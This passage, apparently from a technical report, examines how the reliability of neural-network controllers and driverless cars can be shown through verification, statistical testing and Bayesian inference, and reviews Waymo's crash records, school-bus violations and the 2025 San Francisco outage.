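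The authority must also be able to trust the verifier. In the main track of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One of those eight, ACT, also reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner solved 123. Under the competition's rules, a reported proof counts unless someone produces a valid counterexample, so ACT's result could be a large advance or an undetected bug. The competition recorded no wrong answers from the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

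One remedy is for the verifier to output each proof in a form that a much smaller, separately checked program can confirm. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, an applicant could run several independently written verifiers on the same property, though Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that their mistakes will be independent.

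## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Even with a proof about a network, engineers still have to measure some rates, such as how often a sensor error exceeds its assumed limit or a perception system misses a pedestrian. They can measure these rates directly by running the system in realistic conditions and counting its failures. The length of the test limits how low a failure rate the applicant can claim.

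### Three divided by the rate

The calculation used earlier for simulator crews also works for hours of operation. Suppose a controller fails with probability *p* in each hour, and what happens in one hour has no influence on any other. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*np*). For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, a tester must lengthen the run until that chance falls to 5%:

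e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

If one failure occurs during the test, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. The equation becomes e^(−*np*)(1 + *np*) = 0.05, and *n* rises to about 4.7 / *p*.

| Claimed rate per hour | Hours needed with no failure | Time on one machine | Hours needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4,700 |
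| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 470,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 4.7 billion |

By pooling their hours, a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could support a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour after ten years. A claim of 10⁻⁹, the limit for catastrophic failure conditions, would take the same fleet a thousand years. The calculation assumes that the controller never changes, that the test hours resemble normal service, and that testers notice every failure.

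Even a controller that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is a third of the claimed rate, it has only a 37% chance of finishing 3 / *p* hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true rate about 1/58 of the claimed rate.

### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight control system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

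They then examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's debugging history. For one program in the experimental data, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers had removed one mistake and 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 mistakes to reach the flight control target, and the last of these would take an average of 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs, that average ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

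In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why debugging slows down like this. Testers soon find and fix the mistakes that cause frequent failures. Those that remain rarely cause failures, so fixing one improves the program very little. In tests of a command and control system, the average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 units after 74,364, so a less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much testing.

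Growth models can still help plan a test programme. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied several to 51 months of data on disengagements, in which a human driver took over from one of Waymo's automated cars. They warn against treating a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety, because a driver who trusts an improving system may become worse at noticing when to take over.

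Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, at least two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. Anyone who assumed independence would then report a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

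Littlewood and Strigini found the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they concluded that the target is impossible to demonstrate for complex software. They found that combining test results with structural models and good engineering practice raises the level of reliability one can validate, but not far enough. Since both papers are about counting failures, their conclusions apply equally to a neural network, for which much of the evidence other than test results is missing.

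Testing can support more modest claims, especially for equipment that acts only on demand. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of 10⁻³ failures per demand for its software-based protection system and 10⁻⁴ for a hardwired backup (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). At 99% confidence, the formula requires about 4,600 test demands for the first target and 46,000 for the second, which is feasible if each takes minutes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating the highest levels of reliability this way is very difficult.

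### The 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain, they began with the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe takes

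3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Human drivers would have about three fatalities over that distance, so a car exactly as safe as they are would pass the test only one time in 20. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, allowing for deaths during the test, would take about 5 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need more than 200 years to drive that far.

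These figures are based on the assumptions that every mile is equally dangerous and independent of the others, and that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout. They also leave out everything engineers knew about the car before it went on the road. Engineers who have checked its brakes, proved properties of its controller and tested its fallback have some reason to expect a good result, and the main reply to Kalra and Paddock is an attempt to include that knowledge in the calculation.

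### Adding what the assessor already knows

In Bayesian statistics, the assessor describes their beliefs about the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution called the prior, then updates it with test results using Bayes' theorem. But nobody can justify a complete prior, which has to give a probability for every possible range of failure rates. If a test produces no failures, the updated estimate depends heavily on the prior's shape, so a curve chosen for mathematical convenience can largely determine the answer.

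Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to justify only a few features of the prior. Zhao and colleagues use two of them:

- The assessor has confidence θ, before road testing, that the car meets an engineering goal, a fatality rate of at most ε per mile.
- The rate cannot be below some tiny value, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst or an engine fail however good the software is.

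Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method searches for the one that gives the least confidence that the rate is at most *p*, where *p* is higher than the goal ε.

For a test without fatalities, one can find this worst prior by reasoning. The probability θ has to lie somewhere at or below ε. It helps the claim least at ε itself, where a clean record is least likely among the rates that meet the goal. The remaining 1 − θ does most damage just above *p*, where the claim is false but the car is still fairly likely to produce a clean record. With the prior reduced to these two points, the confidence after *n* miles is

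θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, *p* is the human rate and the goal is a car 100 times safer. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident, 476 million are needed, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. The same formula gives the other values below.

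| Confidence in the goal before testing | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how heavily the amount of testing depends on the prior. An assessor who starts out 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than people is already at least 95% sure that it is as safe as people, without any road test. An assessor who starts out 90% sure needs the test only to reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. A car that was no safer than human drivers would have a 47% chance of passing that test.

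The advantage disappears if someone dies during the test. A death is least likely if the car is almost perfect, so the worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest possible rate, 10⁻¹⁵. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the ordinary calculation. The requirement also becomes sensitive to the lowest possible rate, which hardly mattered before. If that rate were 10⁻¹² instead, about 0.9 billion miles would be enough.

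### Where 90% confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and starting from the fraction that later turned out to be free of safety faults. For a learned controller, establishing that history would itself take a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that one comparable car had met the hundredfold goal, its makers would need 27.5 billion fatality-free miles, and the assessor would need records for at least several such cars.

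A weaker goal would serve almost as well. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, instead of 100 times, the formula requires 76 million miles, only 7 million more. The historical evidence would then require 2.75 billion miles per comparable car, which is still a lot but a tenth of what the stronger goal needs.

The other source that Zhao and colleagues propose is a conventionally verified safety subsystem, as in the Simplex arrangement. Errors shared by the controller and its monitor limit how much confidence this can add. Suppose the main controller alone would be as safe as a human driver. If 5% of its fatal errors happen in conditions that also blind the monitor, such as the low sun in the earlier example, the complete car can be at most 20 times safer than a human driver. An assessor could still argue that the car meets the tenfold goal, but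 not the hundredfold one.

Formal methods for questioning experts can make such judgements more open and less biased, but Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, acknowledge that the evidence may not point to a single correct value for the prior confidence. They recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values. By the formula above, lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 80% doubles the requirement to about 145 million miles. A manufacturer would prefer 90%, so an authority should ask for the records that support it and also see the result using a more sceptical assessor's value.

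Even with these reservations, the method is better than relying on a hidden assumption. Assessors state their beliefs openly, so critics can challenge them, and the calculation gives the least favourable result those beliefs allow. Given only these beliefs, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the engineering goal.

### A clean record that proves too little

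All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao studied what happens if the assessor has some doubt about this. Their model describes equipment that acts on demand, and includes the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, a system that fails once will keep failing and one that succeeds will keep succeeding. Such a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of a perfect record whether it faces ten tests or ten million, so the additional tests add no information.

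In one example, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that outcomes cluster in this way. The minimum confidence the assessor can justify rises at first as successful tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long perfect record is better explained by easy tests, or by equipment that misses failures, than by a system that only just meets its target.

Salako and Zhao (2022) extended their analysis to tests with failures and to driverless cars in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They found that if the assessor is not confident enough at the outset, favourable results will eventually lower confidence, which makes the testing futile. In some cases, a perfect record gave less confidence than a record with a few failures.

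These are worst cases, and testers can reduce the doubt behind them by driving in different weather and cities, and by inserting known faults to check that the logging system detects them. Driving another million miles on the same dry streets would not reduce that doubt.

### Failures without a label

Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether a driving situation is unsafe. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, but an operational log may record only that a failure occurred. Counting both kinds of failure together may not be safe, even if the assessor calculates conservatively.

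Suppose the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. If the monitor makes no errors during the test, missing error-type labels have no effect, since there are no errors to label. After one error, they can greatly change how much more testing is needed. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first error. Restoring 95% confidence then required about 10 billion more correct decisions if the analysis ignored the type of error, but about 10 trillion if it took the type into account.

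The difference arises because the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor almost never misses a danger and that nearly all of its rare errors are false alarms. One missed danger then counts heavily against the belief that the monitor is good. If the assessor has no evidence for a lower limit on each type of error, no finite number of correct decisions can restore the lost confidence.

Where the labels are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of error types and using the worst one. Keeping detailed logs is usually cheaper than driving the extra miles, but someone still has to decide which interventions were necessary. If the car brakes and there is no collision, the log does not show whether there would have been one without braking.

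Their figures are illustrative, and they do not convert the monitor's errors into crashes per mile. At ten decisions a second, 900 billion decisions would take one car nearly 3,000 years, or a fleet of 10,000 cars about 100 days. But successive decisions about the same stretch of empty road are hardly independent, so the fleet would provide much weaker evidence than the count suggests.

### Getting more from each test

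Most miles are uneventful and reveal little about how a car handles danger. Scenario-based testing concentrates on difficult situations. Suppose children run into the road in front of a car once in a million miles. If testers stage this 3,000 times without a collision, the collision rate in that situation is below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Multiplying by the frequency gives

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ collisions per mile,

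which would otherwise take 3 billion miles of ordinary driving to show.

To transfer this result to the road, testers need to know how often the staged situation occurs in real driving, the staged children have to behave like real ones, and the list of dangerous situations has to be complete. Even if test cars drive 10 million miles without meeting a dangerous situation missing from the list, such situations could still occur as often as three times per 10 million miles. If one in ten of them is fatal, they alone would cause 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, almost three times the human rate. Salako and Muhammad cite other researchers' argument that scenario testing needs firmer statistical rules for deciding when to stop and how much risk remains.

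**Importance sampling** applies the same idea to a whole distribution of situations. If a situation *x* has probability *f*(*x*) on the road and *g*(*x*) in the test, each crash in it counts as *f*(*x*) / *g*(*x*) of a crash. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out as a car passes, but a simulator makes half of them do so. Each resulting crash then counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 100,000 simulated passes produce 40 such crashes, the estimated rate is 40 / (100,000 × 5,000), or 8 × 10⁻⁸ per pass. If simulated pedestrians stepped out only as often as real ones, testers would wait an average of 12.5 million passes for a single crash.

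The estimate is sound only if *f* is accurate and the test visits every kind of situation in which the controller crashes. The second condition is hard to meet for learned controllers, because their errors may not occur where people expect difficulty. A tester who tried to challenge the ten-number network by adding sensor noise near the assigned height would never put the aircraft 90 metres too low, where the network's command has the wrong sign. The estimated failure rate would be close to zero and look very precise, despite missing this error.

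Simulation removes most of the limit on how much testing can be done. Butler and Finelli saw little hope in accelerated testing, since a flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second and checking each answer takes time. Today a million simulators running in parallel, at normal speed, could complete 3 billion flight hours in about four months. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, 500 times the distance it had driven on public roads. That would be more than enough for Kalra and Paddock's test if each simulated mile counted as a real one.

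Whether simulated testing counts depends on how often simulated and real outcomes differ. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated failure rate plus this mismatch rate. Suppose testers repeat 100 simulated scenarios on a track and the outcomes always match. The mismatch rate could still be 3%, so even if the car crashes in only one simulated scenario in a million, testers can conclude only that the real crash rate is below about 3%. Comparing measurements such as braking distance provides more information than comparing outcomes, but testers must then also argue that similar measurements lead to similar outcomes.

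Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot illustrates the gap. By the formula, its 1,000 successful simulated runs show a failure rate below 0.3% per run, but with the same setting the real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres from its path, against a limit of 1 metre. More simulated runs would have lowered the 0.3% bound without revealing this problem.

**Fault injection** means deliberately causing a fault, such as a frozen sensor reading, to see whether the system copes. Fault rates are often easier to establish than the rates of traffic situations, because manufacturers have service records for sensors and processors. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the controller survives 3,000 injected failures, the rate of sensor failures that the controller does not survive is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the injected fault must have all the effects of the real one and occur over the same range of moments.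 Boeing's simulator test of MCAS did not meet the first condition, because it left out the false sensor reading and the alerts that came with it. The Qantas A330 would have passed a test that injected single spikes into the sensor data, because it took a pair of spikes to defeat the filter.

### Evidence after a software change

A test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new mistake, and a bad repair can make a program worse without limit. To be as confident as before, the assessor has to be confident that the repair did no harm, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain that confidence except another long run without failures. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019 that the redesign called for after a fatal crash could also make the earlier data obsolete.

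With handwritten code, engineers can at least identify which lines changed and which functions use them, but retraining may change every weight in a network. If engineers retrained the height-hold network on the same flights, starting from different random numbers, the leftover third neuron could end up with a different weight and switch on at a different height. The old and new versions would agree on every training flight, but their outputs could still differ by many degrees when the aircraft was 100 metres too low.

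Discarding all the earlier evidence would be wasteful, however, when most updates are small and intended as improvements. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to two versions by adding one more belief, the assessor's confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. In their example, the old version has completed the 69 million fatality-free miles needed to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

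| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% requires 19 million miles of testing, which would take the hundred cars in the earlier example more than ten months. A company that retrained its network every month would need at least a thousand cars to finish testing each version before replacing it. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, where φ is the confidence that the roads are no more dangerous.

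The 170 million miles in the last row exceed the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had direct reasons to expect the old version to meet its goal but trusts the new one only by comparison with it. An assessor with equally good direct reasons to trust the new version could assess it separately and would again need 69 million. Repeating the proofs, scenario tests and fault injection on the new version could supply those reasons. Engineers can also replay recorded journeys and investigate every case where the two versions act differently, although a replay cannot show how other drivers would have responded to the new behaviour.

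Salako and Muhammad describe related methods for using evidence from earlier versions to support a new one. In one method, the manufacturer introduces the new version in a small fleet and adds cars as the record of safe operation grows. This limits the harm if confidence in the new version was misplaced, but it exposes the public to that version before the manufacturer has demonstrated its safety.

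A manufacturer may also argue that safety depends mainly on a monitor and fallback controller that the update didn't change. Zhao and colleagues consider this a possible reason to treat the failure rate as constant while the learned part changes, but only as a first approximation. Suppose the old network made 100 dangerous errors in a million hours and the monitor caught 99 of them. If a retrained network makes only 20, but the monitor misses four because it was not designed to detect errors of that kind, the car is four times as dangerous as before.

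## Crash records of driverless vehicles in service

Driverless taxis have produced the largest public record of learned controllers operating without a human driver. Most of it comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. When the total was about 170 million, Waymo was adding more than 4 million a week. A December 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars with the company's fifth-generation system, which gives an idea of the fleet's size.

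### Crashes without miles

Since 2021 NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. It does not require them to report their cars' mileage. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes or happened off public roads. They then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

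| Operator | Crashes | Serious enough for a police report |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 |
| Others | 54 | 10 |

These counts include crashes of cars with a human supervisor on board. Among cars without one, Waymo had 64 of the more serious crashes and Cruise had 41. Cruise's crash rate would have been about a third lower than Waymo's if its cars had driven the same distance, but three times as high if they had driven a fifth as far.

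Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other operators, including Tesla. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. A total that combined supervised and driverless miles would not allow a fair comparison, because a supervisor prevents some crashes that the system would otherwise have.

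Researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) assembled 2,450 incidents from all operators up to August 2026 and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. A language model sorted the written descriptions into crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of the total for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

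The ratio is similar without Waymo, but so few crashes remain that the 95% interval runs from zero to almost one in two. A company's cars could also have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash twice as often as human drivers.

### Waymo against human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is Waymo's own research. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those that injured someone were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also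 significantly less frequent, and none of the eleven crash types showed a significant increase.

The result depends on how the researchers built the human benchmark. They began with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. Finally, they multiplied the human rate of injury crashes by 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5, because a federal estimate puts the share of such crashes not reported to the police at 32%. They made no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

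The benchmark also has to count vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and the total mileage includes every vehicle's miles. Dividing the number of crashes by that total would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are in comparison with Waymo.

Waymo applies the same method to its newer mileage on its website. Through June 2026, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74%. The totals by crash type are:

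| Injury crashes, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now front-to-rear collisions. A better controller can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less influence over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind.

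### What outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues read the description of every Waymo incident and removed the minor crashes, rather than scaling up the human figures. They counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

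The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. For cyclists, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 1.19 times the human rate, but with only three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later data, with more than five times the mileage, show a clear improvement.

The two studies differ most on San Francisco's human drivers. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's method matches its driving better, but it makes the result depend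 on a model of local risk. Still, Waymo's latest injury crash rate is less than half of the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for human drivers across all four cities. The finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers therefore seems secure, but the size of the difference is less certain.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless cars that were empty when they crashed. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison injured someone, against 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car was occupied, 44% of crashes injured someone, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

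Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment.

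All of these studies rely to some extent on company data. The crash and claim rates depend on Waymo's mileage figures. Jang's comparison needs no mileage but relies on crash reports that the operators write, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions in such reports were partly blacked out. They also caution that a car that crashes less often than people do is not necessarily safe, since the human average includes drunk, distracted or aggressive drivers.

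### How many deaths to expect

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The available figures allow a rough check. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring

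271.3 × 10⁶ × 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 6 fatal crashes.

The national rate gives a lower number. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would mean 3.6 deaths. The national rate counts people killed, whereas the local rate counts every driver involved in a fatal crash, regardless of fault. Waymo's data also include crashes regardless of fault, so the local rate is the closer match.

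Waymo's data imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. At most three of them can have been fatal. With six expected, the record would support these conclusions at 95% confidence:

| Fatal crashes in the record | Waymo's true rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 times the human rate |
| 1 | 0.8 times |
| 2 | 1.05 times |
| 3 | 1.3 times |

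The record can therefore show that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers only if it contains at most one fatal crash. The total mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 would be needed, but they assumed no deaths.

The evidence about serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had three serious-injury crashes, against 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Deaths would normally fall along with serious injuries, and Waymo's cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk. But a learned controller might avoid ordinary crashes and still make a rare fatal error, and this record is too short to rule that out.

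The record is even shorter by aviation's standards. If the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they have driven for about 18 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time support a claim that the serious crash rate is no higher than about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is some 400 times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

### Stopped school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating a report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had failed to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Drivers in Texas must stop for such a bus, and the school district in Austin, which has cameras on its buses, documented 19 more cases. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

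On November 5 Waymo wrote to reassure the Austin school district about its software updates, but five of the 19 school bus violations came after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo says it finished installing a fix on November 17. Three days later, the district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 cars in December. By late January the district had counted 23 violations (Education Week, 2026), some of them after the recall, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

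In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

None of the cars hit anyone, so these violations do not appear in any of the crash rates above. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, since many human drivers also pass stopped buses. But a count of violations is not enough to test the claim, which would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how often human drivers pass them in the same places.

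Waymo's cars also all run the same software, so a weakness in one is likely to be in all of them, whereas when one person drives past a stopped school bus, the next driver may still stop. Because buses stop at the same places every school day, the cars can make the same error repeatedly. The shared software should also make the error easier to correct, since one update reaches the whole fleet, but the first update was not enough to correct this one.

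One incident had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026. The car then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

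Here the automated system had stopped correctly, then moved again because of a person's mistake. A safety assessment that counts remote assistance as protection has to include the chance that the advice is wrong, just as an aircraft safety assessment has to include the chance that a pilot misreads an alarm.

### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals and disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a remote agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for confirmation added to the congestion. Waymo eventually directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

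Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 600 cars each ask for help every half hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That would keep ten agents busy, and a cautious company might employ 20. Now suppose the power fails, and each car asks again after six minutes of driving. Each answer takes a minute because the scene is more confusing. Twenty agents can give 20 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 30 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and stands still for the other 24. To avoid the wait, the company would need more than 80 agents at once.

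The example understates the delay in one respect, because it assumes that a car can leave as soon as it has its answer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone would have had to work out which car to move first, and that is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction helps decide who should fix the problem, but the two are hard to separate in a safety argument, because the cars' fallback is to stop and ask for help, and how safe that is depends on how soon somebody answers. An assessor who measured response times on ordinary days would have found them short. The power cut increased the number of requests and also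 weakened the network that carried them, just as low sun can blind both a controller and its monitor. An earthquake, flood or fire could do the same, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that such a disaster could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A regulator could, for example, require an operator to show how its fleet behaves when every car requests remote assistance and none receives it. Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, as Smart Cities Dive reports. The update should reduce the number of requests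 in the next power cut, though not necessarily in a different kind of emergency.

### Last year's cars on last year's roads

Crash records measure the safety of the software that was driving when the crashes occurred. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them up would give less certain results. This is reasonable for measuring the company's overall effect on safety, but a dangerous new release would at first hardly change the average.

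The fleet's crash record can reveal a rise in injury crashes within weeks, but it takes much longer to reveal a rise in the rarer crashes that kill or seriously injure people. Suppose an update doubled the rate of all crashes. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have about 21 injury crashes in four weeks instead of 11, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Serious-injury crashes would rise from about two a year to between four and five, which could easily be due to chance.

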